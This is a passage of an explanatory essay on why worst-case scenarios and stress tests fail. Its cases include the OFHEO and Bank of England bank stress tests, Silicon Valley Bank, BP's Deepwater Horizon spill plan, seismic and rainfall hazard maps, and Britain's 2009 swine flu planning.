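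The auditors were right that any assumption would be speculative, but leaving new loans out was also an assumption, and an unrealistic one. OFHEO could have run the test assuming cautious managers and then reckless ones, and published the range of results. A range would not have given the regulator the single figure it needed for required capital, which may be why the option was unattractive.

Frame and colleagues criticise OFHEO for using a scenario in which house prices rose for ten quarters, and for leaving its model unchanged. They do not blame it merely for choosing a scenario milder than the real crash, since hardly anyone expected an 18% fall and a test severe enough to rule out any failure might have cost more than it saved.

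### A chance of one in 500,000

In March 2002, before the test took effect, Fannie Mae published a study it had commissioned from the economists Joseph Stiglitz, who had won the Nobel prize the year before, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag. They put the chance of the stress scenario at "substantially less than one in 500,000" and concluded that if the companies held enough capital to pass the test, the risk to the government was "effectively zero". They calculated the expected cost of guaranteeing $1 trillion of the companies' debt as $1 trillion divided by 500,000, or $2 million.

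Stiglitz and colleagues arrived at this figure by simulating three million possible futures from past data. They had monthly interest rates from 1958 onward. Because this data had a fat tail, they drew the simulated rate shocks from the historical record instead of assuming a normal distribution. They had fewer than twenty yearly figures for credit losses, which later ruined the companies. With so little data, they assumed that random shocks to the logarithm of the loss rate were normally distributed.

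The scenario was rare mostly because it was so detailed. Across all starting points, interest rates fell as far as OFHEO required in 49,777 of the three million simulations, or about one in 60. They also stayed low for nine more years in 29,709 simulations, or about one in 100. The number dropped to zero only when Stiglitz and colleagues also required short-term and long-term rates to stay within 10% of a particular relationship to each other for those nine years. This condition made the scenario much less likely but hardly more dangerous, so preparing for it added little protection.

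The study also assumed that a company able to survive the scenario could fail only in a worse one, and so concluded that failure was even less likely than the scenario. But the companies failed although the full scenario never occurred. Interest rates did not move by six points and stay there for a decade. A fall in house prices was enough, because it caused far larger losses than OFHEO had calculated for a fall of that size.

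Stiglitz and colleagues acknowledged this danger, warning that the model might omit or misrepresent parts of the economy and that very rare events are hard to analyse. They argued that even a tenfold error would leave the expected cost small, and that the extra 30% of capital offered some protection. But the extra capital was a percentage of the calculated requirement, so it was also too low when that requirement was several times too low. For the mortgages that Frame and colleagues studied, the calculated requirement was sometimes below zero, because expected fees exceeded expected losses.

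### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very small calculated probability is seldom the real one. An expert who calculates a risk gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. The full probability has a second part:

*P*(failure) = *P*(failure | sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(failure | unsound) × *P*(unsound).

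The vertical bar means "given that the model is". Take the estimate of one in 500,000 as the chance of failure if the model is sound. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and that the company would then have a 5% chance of failing. The result is

0.000002 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000502, or about one in 2,000.

This is about 250 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the second part. If a better simulation reduced the first figure from one in 500,000 to one in three million, the total would still be about one in 2,000. Anyone estimating the risk should therefore spend less effort on how rare the scenario is and more on whether the model works.

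A 1% chance that the model is wrong seems low, judging by the evidence Ord and colleagues found on how often careful work is wrong. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. A ten-year forecast of how millions of borrowers will behave in unprecedented conditions is surely less reliable than a typical paper in a good journal. There is no comparable evidence for the 5%, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this term is usually the hardest to estimate.

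High stakes and expert knowledge do not prevent such errors. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy.

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong nearly always raises the estimate of a very small risk. If the calculated risk is one in 500,000, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. When the calculated risk is 40%, a faulty model could just as easily have overstated it as understated it, so the correction matters little for ordinary risks. It might change a 10% risk to 10.001%.

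Another objection is that no model is certain, so the part of the risk estimate that covers the model being wrong never disappears. Ord and colleagues reply that it shrinks if an independent method reaches the same answer. This works only if the two methods don't share a weakness. Two banks that fit different equations to data from the same ten calm years could both underestimate losses in a crisis, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

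### When everyone sells at once

A stress test model may predict defaults correctly and still miss most of the damage if it leaves out second-round effects, which are the further losses caused by how people and institutions react to the first shock. Most models in use before 2008 left these effects out, as did the simple models in Alfaro and Drehmann's study.

One such effect is a *fire sale*, in which many owners have to sell at the same time. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded by £5 billion from shareholders (its capital) and £95 billion from lenders, so its assets are 20 times its capital. If it loses £1 billion on bad loans, it has £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital. To return to a ratio of 20, it must sell £19 billion of assets and keep £80 billion. If other banks are selling the same things, prices fall. A fall of only 2% costs the bank another £1.6 billion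 on the assets it kept, which is more than it lost on the loans, and it must sell again. An analyst who counts only the £1 billion lost on bad loans leaves out these later losses.

Banks also hoard cash. In 2007 nobody knew which banks owned the securities backed by failing American mortgages, so each bank kept its money in case it needed it and refused to lend to others that might be in trouble. A bank that relied on overnight loans from other banks could then run out of cash even if its own loans were good. The Basel Committee found that banks had generally underestimated the connection between falling markets and their own ability to borrow.

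Panic also undermines diversification. A bank might have ten holdings, each with a standard deviation of £10 million. If their values move independently, gains on some tend to offset losses on others, and the standard deviation of the total is √10 × £10 million, or about £32 million. If all ten move together, it is £100 million. The correlation, the usual measure of how closely values move together, is zero in the first case and one in the second. Haldane warned that in a crisis correlations "invariably head towards one", so a bank that uses correlations from calm years will greatly overestimate how well diversification protects it.

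Haldane used the share prices of major British banks to estimate their value at risk, the usual measure of a bad day's loss. Extending the data beyond July 2007 to include the crisis raised it by almost 60% on average. He then recalculated each bank's risk assuming that other banks were in trouble at the same time. This raised the median by about another 40%, and for some banks the risk almost doubled. Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual losses, so these figures are only a rough guide. But he thought the difference could decide whether a bank survived if its assets were more than 20 times its capital.

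Many banks could not have calculated such effects, because separate departments tested separate risks. In a 2005 survey that Haldane cites, only a small minority of firms considered several shocks at once. The Basel Committee describes banks whose retail lenders were cutting back on risky American mortgages while their traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. A bank-wide test would have brought the two groups together.

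### The Bank of England's test of 2021

Supervisors made their scenarios much harsher after 2008. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official who now directs Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, argues in a 2026 article for the Systemic Risk Centre that the models have not improved to match. His main example is the Bank's 2021 stress test, in which the initial fall in global growth was about seven standard deviations from the historical average.

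In the scenario described in the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2021), British GDP fell by 9%, house prices fell by about a third, and unemployment reached 11.9%. The Bank measured the effect on the banks by their capital as a percentage of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. For the eight banks together, this ratio fell from 15.9% to 10.5%, well above the required 7.6%, and no bank fell below its own requirement.

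Aikman thinks this result fails the "sniff test" because the Bank made the economy terrible but left the financial system in surprisingly good order. No large foreign bank collapsed in a disorderly way, and no investment funds or other lenders brought down the banks that dealt with them. Banks could still borrow, though at a higher price. They knew in advance when the recession would reach its lowest point, which no real banker does. The test also assumed they would save capital by cutting dividends, although in 2020 the Bank had felt it necessary to ask them to. To calculate losses, the Bank relied heavily on the banks' own models, which analysts had mostly fitted to calm periods or to crises that governments had softened with support.

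The Bank's own account confirms some of this. Its scenario had smaller movements in asset prices than its usual annual tests, with British shares falling by only 20%, and no separate scenario for trading losses. The Bank also required banks to keep meeting the demand for loans. This is demanding for each bank, but it rules out a credit crunch that would deepen the recession for all of them. But the Bank also assumed no new government support, which was harsher than what happened in 2020.

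The size of the fall in capital was also partly built into the test. In 2020 the Bank had looked for recessions that would reduce the capital ratio by 5.2 percentage points, the same as in its 2019 test. It called this a reverse stress test, although it had started from a loss the banks could bear rather than from their failure. One of the recessions it found became the model for the 2021 scenario, in which the ratio fell by 5.5 points. If the Bank's models understated losses, it would have needed an implausibly deep recession to produce a fall of that size, and seven standard deviations is at least consistent with this.

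Some defenders of the tests say that supervisors deliberately make scenarios extreme to compensate for models they know to be too gentle. This can give a sensible total for losses, but Aikman objects that it turns the exercise into a search for the expected answer. Extreme scenarios also cannot correct for what a model omits. If a bank is weak because it depends on overnight borrowing, and the model does not include panics, a deeper recession will not expose that weakness.

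The rival explanation is that the banks are much stronger. The Bank of England puts the same capital ratio at 4.3% in 2007, little more than a quarter of its level at the end of 2020. In the 2021 test, the eight banks' combined ratio would have had to fall 50% further than it did to reach the requirement. That margin is substantial, although OFHEO's forecasts of defaults were wrong by more. The margin was also much thinner at some banks. Lloyds Banking Group (2021) reported passing with a ratio of 7.8% against a requirement of 7.7%, after allowing for the steps its managers would take to save capital.

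An estimate based on share prices was gloomier. Aikman calculates that major British banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital in a severe market fall. He accepts that such measures are imperfect, and bank shares can also be cheap because investors expect low profits. The banks' survival of the pandemic doesn't settle how resilient they are, because central banks intervened on an enormous scale in March 2020 to keep markets working. British banks have more capital and are certainly safer than in 2007, but the 2021 test is weak evidence of how much safer, because the Bank left out much of what made 2008 so destructive.

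### Rising interest rates and the failures of 2023

The standard scenarios had not covered the rise in interest rates that led to the next banking crisis. Central banks normally cut rates in a recession, so supervisors who imagine a deep recession usually imagine low rates too. The Bank of England's 2021 scenario included a negative policy rate, and the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 kept short-term rates close to zero. Instead, inflation rose, and by February 2023 the Federal Reserve had raised its rate to more than 4.5%.

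When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its price if the market rate goes to 4%. Silicon Valley Bank in California had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds when rates were low. American accounting rules allowed it to value most of them at cost because it meant to hold them until they matured, so the losses did not reduce its reported capital. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling other bonds. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed it on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic Bank on 1 May.

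Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take part in the Federal Reserve's test until 2024, so these failures do not show that the test gave it a false pass. But the usual scenario would have helped the bank, because it had falling interest rates, which make old bonds more valuable. Even a scenario with rising rates might have produced only a small loss, unless the model also allowed for customers leaving and forcing the bank to sell bonds it had valued at cost. OFHEO, despite its mistakes, had made its companies prepare for rates to move in either direction. The Bank of England had sometimes done the same, and its 2019 scenario included a rise to 4%.

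The Bank returned to rising rates in a later test. According to City A.M.'s *Bank of England says UK’s big banks passed stress test*, the combined capital ratio fell from 14.2% to 10.8%, against a requirement of 6.9%. Sam Woods, who heads the Bank's supervisory arm, said the most striking thing was how much less capital the banks had used than in the last test on that scale. Banks earn more on their loans when rates are high, so the lower use of capital may well reflect real strength, but models that were too gentle would produce the same result. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew how closely the models' past forecasts matched banks' later losses, and Aikman complains that supervisors publish little about this.

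## What a harsh scenario costs the people who set it

Banks before 2008 employed plenty of people who could have imagined a deep recession. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority began a series of seminars with banks on stress testing. Haldane recalled in his 2009 speech that, at the first one, officials asked the bankers which scenarios they routinely used. The scenarios were very modest, and the officials asked why. He could think of two respectable reasons: short memories, and the difficulty of modelling how one bank's troubles spread to others.

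One banker gave a simpler explanation, which was that nobody gained by running a severe test and showing it to management. If a shock that large came, the banker said, the people who had run the test would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers stared at their shoes. The officials were aghast, but Haldane thought the crisis had since proved the banker right.

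This is a single remark by an unnamed banker, retold later. Haldane had better evidence from a later exercise, in which the authorities asked banks to test themselves against a recession like the one already under way. Some replied that it would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year to satisfy the capital rules. A bank that needs months to run the most obvious test cannot be using its tests to decide how much to lend. Haldane called the practice "regulatory camouflage". *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*, a news report on the speech, adds that the Basel Committee had complained a month earlier that banks often ignored their own results.

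### Two conflicts of interest

Inside a bank, risk managers argue for caution while traders and lenders argue for more business, and in good years the traders and lenders have the advantage. Suppose a risk manager calculates that a 20% fall in house prices would wipe out five years of profit on mortgages. If her superiors believe her, they must lend less now, and a rival will take the customers. In most years house prices do not fall, and she seems to have cost the bank money. The Bank of England's market contacts told it that banks were anxious to match their competitors' returns. AI developers also face this pressure.

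The other conflict is between the bank and the state. A government can announce that it will let a large bank fail, but it will change its mind when the bank is about to fail if the failure would bring down other banks. Economists call this a *time-consistency* problem, because the threat makes sense when it is made but not when it has to be carried out. The banks whose failure would do the most damage have the greatest need to prepare, but they have the least reason to because they are the most certain to be rescued.

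Rescue does not protect everyone, though. By Haldane's figures, bank shares had lost almost 60% of their value by early 2009, even with the state's help. Shareholders had good reason to want harsher tests, but few seem to have demanded them. Either they did not see the danger or they had little control over the people who ran the tests.

### A small model of who pays

A simple calculation shows how much difference such conflicts could make. It is an illustration and describes no real bank. A planner buys *s* units of protection at a cost of *c* each. The chance of an event too large for that protection is 1/*s*, so ten units leave a 10% chance. Such an event causes a loss *L*. The planner bears a share *f* of the loss, and other people bear the rest. Her expected cost is

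*cs* + *fL*/*s*.

More protection costs her more but reduces her expected loss. The total is lowest when one more unit would cost exactly as much as it saves her, which happens when *c* = *fL*/*s*². Rearranged, this gives

*s* = √(*fL*/*c*).

The table uses a cost of £1 million per unit and a loss of £100 million, so *L*/*c* is 100.

| Planner's share of the loss | Protection she chooses | Chance of being overwhelmed | Her expected cost | Other people's expected cost | Total |
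|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 units | 10% | £20m | £0 | £20m |
| A quarter | 5 units | 20% | £10m | £15m | £25m |
| One twenty-fifth | 2 units | 50% | £4m | £48m | £52m |

A planner who bears a quarter of the loss buys half as much protection as one who bears all of it, which doubles the chance of being overwhelmed. This choice is rational for her. Buying ten units instead of five would raise her own expected cost by £2.5 million and lower other people's by £7.5 million, and her employer might reasonably question spending money for their benefit.

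The planner in the table pays the full cost of protection. If she paid a quarter of both the cost and the loss, the shares would cancel out and she would choose ten units again. Somebody who spends other people's money and takes all the blame for a disaster would choose too much protection. A planner who bears a small share of the loss therefore sets mild scenarios only if she bears a larger share of the cost.

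A planner can make the same choice by honest mistake. One who bears the whole loss, but believes that disasters are a quarter as likely as they are, also buys five units. Nobody can tell from a mild scenario whether the planner was selfish or mistaken without evidence about what the planner knew and what they would have lost by correcting the error.

### Supervisors and bad results

A bad stress-test result is awkward for supervisors, even though they bear none of a bank's losses and earn none of its profits. In his article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Aikman points out that the authority running a stress test is often the one that supervises the banks. If it finds that many of them are weak, people will ask why it allowed them to become weak, whereas a good result looks like proof that it did its job.

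Career incentives also discourage harsh scenarios. Senior officials move between central banks, international institutions and, eventually, the banks themselves. Aikman argues that in this small professional world, officials are rewarded much more for a test that calms the markets than for one that upsets them.

He finds signs of the drift in how the Bank of England has described its results. In 2016 it reported inadequate capital at Royal Bank of Scotland, Barclays and Standard Chartered. In 2017 it announced that, for the first time since the tests began, no bank needed to strengthen its position. By 2021 it was describing the test as a "cross-check" on its existing judgement that the system was resilient.

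The International Monetary Fund, which does not supervise the banks it tests, found in October 2020 that capital ratios at about 30% of the world's systemically important banks would fall below 8% in its scenario. Aikman offers this as evidence that an outsider gets less comforting answers. The comparison is loose because the Fund tested a different group of banks against a different scenario. Falling below 8% also doesn't necessarily mean failing the Bank of England's test, which Lloyds passed in 2021 with a ratio of 7.8%.

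The 2016 result counts against a strong version of the argument, since the Bank had the same two roles then and still published bad news. Aikman complains that officials do too little to challenge results that look implausibly good, but he does not accuse anyone of rigging the tests. An official acting in good faith who calculates that half the banks would fail will check the spreadsheet again before telling anyone, but may not if it shows that they would all survive. Over several years, that difference alone would make the published results too optimistic.

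### Fantasy documents

The Rutgers sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans *fantasy documents* when they reassure people more than they prepare them. He came to the idea in Alaska. In an essay for the University of Chicago Press, he recalls discovering in the public library in Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The pipeline's owners did have a spill plan, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill tested that plan in March 1989. Clarke's field report from that summer describes a state official urging the head of the pipeline company to get aircraft ready with chemicals to disperse the oil. Some of the aircraft and chemicals were as far away as Arizona.

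Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* that plans for such disasters often have no chance of working but still serve companies and the public as symbols of control. He and Charles Perrow, another sociologist, studied the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service, and concluded that organisations use unrealistic plans to justify risky systems to themselves as well as to outsiders. On this view, the people who write a fantasy document may well believe it, because they have little or no experience of the event and nothing shows that the plan is wrong as long as the event does not happen.

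A plan can fail without being a fantasy, because even a careful planner can be unlucky. A fairer test is whether the people who wrote or approved the plan could have seen from its text that it would not work.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well, about 5,000 feet below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. BP had a spill plan of nearly 600 pages for the region. According to Judge Carl Barbier's findings in *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"*, BP submitted the plan on 29 June 2009, and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, approved it 22 days later.

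BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) gives the worst case for an exploratory well as a blowout of 250,000 barrels a day, calculated with an MMS formula. BOEM's *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A*, from one of the agencies that succeeded MMS, estimates the actual flow in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout at 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day.

| | BP's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from the well | 250,000 barrels a day | 53,000–62,000 barrels a day |
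| Amount of oil | equipment listed for an initial 250,000 barrels | about 4.9 million barrels in 87 days |
| Skimming from the surface | capacity of 491,721 barrels a day | 67,143 barrels in total by early July |

BP's worst-case flow was therefore four to five times the real one. PEER, an environmental group for public employees, attacked the plan for "wildly optimistic projections" of the size of a spill, but on this measure the group was mistaken. The plan was mild, however, about how long a spill might last. BP drew up its equipment list for an initial spill equal to one day of its own worst case, and the real well released almost twenty times that much in total. BP's estimates of where oil might come ashore, made with a government computer model, stopped at 30 days.

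The claims about the response were far more optimistic. BP expected 237,500 barrels to remain on the water after evaporation and natural dispersal, and it listed skimming vessels that could supposedly collect twice that in a day. *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives the total skimmed in the first eleven weeks as 67,143 barrels, or fewer than 900 a day. Directly comparing this figure with the claimed capacity is unfair, because skimmers cannot collect oil that never reaches them and responders burned or dispersed a good deal of it. Still, the skimmed oil was only about 1.5% of what had left the well by then.

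A reader could have noticed before any oil escaped that BP had too little temporary storage. It listed room for 299,066 barrels, which the skimmers would have filled in about 30 hours even if they had picked up only the 237,500 barrels that BP expected to find each day. A Legal Planet post asked where the rest was supposed to go, and found no sign that anyone at MMS or the Coast Guard had raised the question. The post also criticised BP for giving a lower skimming capacity, 339,207 barrels a day, elsewhere in the same appendix. This criticism is weaker, because the lower figure is for a different site with its own list of equipment.

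The most important omission was a way to stop the flow. *BP's Role*, from the drilling contractors' association IADC, reproduces the presidential commission's finding that BP had no tested method except drilling a relief well, which takes months. Barbier's timeline shows that BP's engineers had to improvise. By 23 April they had identified two main options, a containment dome and a capping stack, which is a set of valves fitted on top of the well. They lowered a dome in early May but couldn't put it in place because ice-like crystals formed inside it. They capped the well on 15 July. BP took twelve weeks to carry out an idea its engineers had within three days, which suggests that it could have had a cap ready beforehand if anyone had thought it worth paying for.

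BP's plan fits Clarke's description well. In it, BP promised more than it could deliver, and anyone could have checked the storage figures. *Contingency Planning*, an article on the lessons of the spill, found no sign that BP or the government had ever run a full-scale test of their worst-case plans. Clarke told Grist for *The 7 dumbest things in BP's spill response plan* (2010) that such documents "let everybody get through the day".

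The plan also shows that an institution can adopt a harsh scenario without buying more protection, which the model assumes it must do. BP could accept a flow of 250,000 barrels a day because it only had to claim that its skimmers could handle even more, and MMS did not require proof.

### Error, rules and too few staff

Self-interest does not explain all of this. BP's enormous figure for skimming seems to have come from an official method. *How Much is Enough*, by John Caplis, who works for another of the agencies that replaced MMS, describes the method's history. After the Exxon Valdez spill, American agencies adopted a measure called *effective daily recovery capacity*, which estimates how much oil a skimmer can collect in a day. They compared the total for all the equipment in a plan with the worst-case spill. Deepwater Horizon exposed a serious weakness in this method. The total does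 not show how much oil the machines will find, or whether they can work in high waves. A conscientious planner who followed the official method could have produced a figure much like BP's.

BP was not unusual. *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place To Deal With a Spill*, carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a congressional hearing on the plans of five oil companies, all written by the same small Texas contractor. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and three gave the telephone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005. The contractor's name also appears on the cover of ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009). These errors look more like the result of copying than an attempt to deceive, but the companies would presumably have read the plans more carefully if they had expected to use them.

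Regulators may also have had less power than their critics assume. In *Alaska Wilderness League v. Jewell* (2015), a case about Shell's Arctic spill plans, the Ninth Circuit accepted the regulator's view that Congress had allowed it only to check whether a plan met six listed requirements. An official who reads the law that way has little room to reject a plan whose promises seem unlikely to be kept.

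MMS was short of people too. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) cites the commission staff's finding that MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's attempts to contain the well. One of them compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. British officials gave a similar reason for not preparing more pandemic scenarios. But the size of a regulator's staff is also someone's decision. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's conclusion that collecting the government's revenue from offshore oil gave MMS "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

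The cost-sharing model explains BP's behaviour poorly. Barbier assigned 67% of the fault for the spill to two BP companies. If BP had expected to bear two-thirds of the loss, the model predicts that it would have bought about 82% (√0.67) of the ideal protection. A court's division of fault is only a rough guide to what managers expected to pay, but having no tested way to cap a well is a much larger shortfall than 18%. Either the people who made the decisions expected to bear far less of the loss than the company did, or they thought a blowout on this scale was almost impossible.

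The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill favoured a mixture of the two. Its 2011 report blamed a "false sense of security", which grew because there had been no major crisis and deepwater wells were extremely profitable. The long period without a crisis made the danger look small, as it had for the banks, and the profits gave nobody a reason to examine it more closely.

Interests may therefore explain why such errors last better than how they begin. Twenty-one years after the Exxon Valdez spill, responders in the Gulf still relied on floating barriers, dispersants and skimmers. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill found in a separate staff paper that neither the industry nor the government had put enough money into better clean-up technology since then. The official measure of skimming capacity, introduced after the Exxon Valdez, was still in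 use. Correcting it would have meant buying more equipment or approving fewer wells, and until 2010 keeping it had done the companies and their regulator very little harm.

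## How often worst cases are exceeded, and when a mild one is justified

Most of what outsiders know about planning scenarios comes from inquiries, lawsuits and engineering reports that followed a disaster. Governments seldom hold inquiries into sea walls that worked, so a collection of these records will make worst-case scenarios seem nearly always too mild, whether or not they are.

Suppose 100 towns each build to a correctly calculated 100-year flood. Over ten years, about ten of them will still have a worse flood. If only those ten publish inquiry reports, a reader of the reports will find that the planned flood was too small in every case. The 67% figure for the 43 banking crises has the same limitation.

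Inquiries also tend to find ignored warnings, partly because they have the staff and legal powers to look for them. Hallett and her team identified more than 18,000 relevant documents for the first part of their work. Nobody has searched the files of the ninety dry towns, where engineers may have written equally worried memos. An ignored warning can still prove that someone made a mistake, as it did when TEPCO left its pumps unprotected, but it does not show that organisations whose limits were not exceeded had behaved any better.

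### How many exceedances to expect

If 1,000 towns each have a 1% chance of a flood above their defences in any year, and the floods are independent, an average of ten towns will flood each year even if the planners made no mistakes. The number will vary by chance, but it would reach twenty or more in only about one year in 300, so a year like that would be good evidence that the defences were weaker than the engineers had claimed.

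One storm can raise every river in a region, so real floods are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 towns lie in 20 river basins of 50 towns each, and all the towns in a basin flood together. The average is still ten floods a year, but about 82% of years have none, and in the other 18% at least 50 towns flood. A year with twenty or more floods is no longer surprising and proves very little.

In *Unsurprising surprises*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2018) examined record-breaking months of rain and heat across the United States. Once they allowed for correlations between neighbouring places and between successive months, the number of broken records looked much less remarkable, and they questioned earlier studies that had treated each observation as independent.

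A fair count of how often worst cases are exceeded therefore has to start from limits with a stated probability, include the places where nothing happened, and allow for events that strike many places at once. Many official worst cases have no stated probability. If a scenario is chosen because it is "severe but plausible", nobody can say how often events should exceed it.

Banks' value-at-risk limits are much easier to check. Under rules that the Basel Committee introduced in 1996, a bank calculates a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days, then counts the days on which it does. In a year of 250 trading days, it should expect 2.5 such days. Supervisors accept up to four without question. At ten or more they presume that the model is wrong, since an accurate model would produce that many in less than one year in 3,000. But the test covers only fairly ordinary bad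 days, so a model can pass it for years and still badly underestimate the loss that would ruin the bank.

### Earthquakes and rainstorms

Seismologists have made some of the most careful counts. A seismic hazard map gives, for each place, a level of shaking with a stated return period, and building codes rely on these levels. If the return period is *T* years, the share of places that should have experienced stronger shaking at least once in *t* years is

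1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

For a 2,500-year map and 1,008 years of records, the expected share is 33%. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) compared the expected share with the historical record in five places.

| Place | Return period of map | Years of records | Expected share above the mapped level | Share found |
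|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 years | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 475 years | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 475 years | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France | 475 years | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 years | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Every one of these maps predicted stronger shaking than the historical records show, but part of the gap comes from the records and how they are compared with the maps. Most of the records predate modern instruments, so historians have taken descriptions of cracked walls and fallen chimneys and scored them on an intensity scale. The maps give acceleration, which has to be converted to intensity before the two can be compared. The usual formula works well for typical shaking but gives too high a score for unusually strong shaking, the kind that matters most in a hazard map. Correcting the formula in California removed 40% to 70% of the gap, and allowing for small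 earthquakes missing from the records removed another 10% to 15%.

Salditch and colleagues found no sign of a general fault in the mapping method. Seth Stein, one of the team, says in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024) that the shaking maps predict may still be too high in some places and too low in others, especially where the record is short.

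Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, avoided the conversion problem by using only instrument records. They counted how often shaking at the 143 Italian stations that had operated longest between 1973 and 2019 exceeded the level on each of three national hazard maps. One earthquake can shake dozens of stations, so they simulated 500,000 fifty-year histories for each map to find the range of counts consistent with it. They also allowed for the 9% of earthquakes that a typical station missed. The table gives their results for peak acceleration on the map used in Italy's building code.

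| Return period | Exceedances recorded | Range consistent with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 46 | 76–140 |
| 475 years | 8 | 4–19 |
| 975 years | 4 | 1–11 |
| 2,475 years | 2 | 0–5 |

The 36 tests covered three maps, four return periods and three measures of shaking. The maps failed ten tests, eight of them at the 50-year level. In all ten, the stations had recorded shaking above the mapped level less often than the map predicted, so no map failed for being too mild.

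This is probably the fairest count available, but it has limitations. Most of the period predates the maps, so the count tests how well they fit the past more than how well they forecast. Some strong shaking may be missing from the data, which would make the maps look more cautious than they are. Hazard maps of this kind cover only the main shock in each series of earthquakes, so Iervolino and colleagues left out aftershocks, which a damaged building also has to survive.

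American rainfall standards have done worse. Engineers size drains, retention ponds and dams using official curves of how often heavy rain falls. Statisticians produce these curves on the assumption that the climate does not change. *US infrastructure unprepared for increasing frequency of extreme storms* (2019), a news release from the American Geophysical Union, describes a study in which the hydrologist Daniel Wright and two colleagues compared the curves with records from more than 900 weather stations between 1950 and 2017. They found that extreme storms had become 85% more frequent in the eastern United States and 51% more frequent in the west. In some regions, the supposed 100-year storm could now be expected about every 40 years.

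This did not necessarily mean more floods. *Study claims stormwater infrastructure design standards fail to keep pace* (Water Environment Federation, 2019) quotes a passage from the study acknowledging that the trend had "not yet translated into observable increases in flood risks". But a standard that storms exceed two and a half times as often as stated is too mild by its own definition. As with the design hurricane in New Orleans, it was too mild because nobody had revised it to match newer evidence.

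The two counts do not support the claim that institutions generally set their limits too low. Italian seismologists worked with stated probabilities and a hazard that changes slowly, and they seem, if anything, to have been cautious. The American rainfall curves were wrong because the hazard was changing.

### Swine flu

Britain's 2009 swine flu pandemic is a rare example of a formally reviewed event in which the worst case did not happen. Before the outbreak, planners had allowed for up to 750,000 deaths. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) describes how officials lowered the figure as the virus spread. On 16 July they published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, with 30% of the population ill and 0.35% of those dying. In September they cut the death rate to 0.1%, which gave 19,000 deaths. In October they reduced the share falling ill to 12% and the number of further deaths to 1,000.

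By 18 March 2010, 457 people had died, so the July figure was about 140 times too high. The October figure was much closer, since about 320 people died after that month.

Planners had not meant the worst case as a forecast, but some of the people Hine interviewed thought the method of building a scenario from the most pessimistic value of every quantity was too harsh. If three independent quantities each have a 10% chance of being as bad as planners assume, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three will be. The resulting scenario can be far more extreme than anybody intended, though less so if the quantities tend to be bad together.

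Early data also made the virus look deadlier than it was, because doctors mostly saw people ill enough to seek help. If 10 of 2,000 known patients die, the death rate appears to be 0.5%, but if another 18,000 people caught the virus and hardly noticed, it is 0.05%. Many people also turned out to have some immunity. By the second wave there was enough data to correct for this, and Hine found the forecasts for that wave very accurate.

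The excess caution cost money and made the response harder to adjust. Williams (2010) reported in the magazine Public Finance that the total cost to the public sector was £1.2 billion, of which about £655 million had gone on preparations before the pandemic. The government signed contracts for 132 million doses of vaccine, enough for two per person. It later increased its order from the main supplier to 90 million doses but took fewer than 35 million. Contributors to the review told Hine that switching from a plan designed for a worse pandemic had been hard, and that officials had kept testing suspected cases and tracing contacts for longer than was useful.

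She still judged the response "proportionate and effective" and thought the preparations were good value. She described the alternative of planning for the most likely outcome, watching events closely and changing course if necessary. This works for measures that officials can expand quickly, but less well for vaccines, because ministers had to decide on the first orders in May, when scientists could not yet rule out a severe pandemic and the earliest deliveries were months away.

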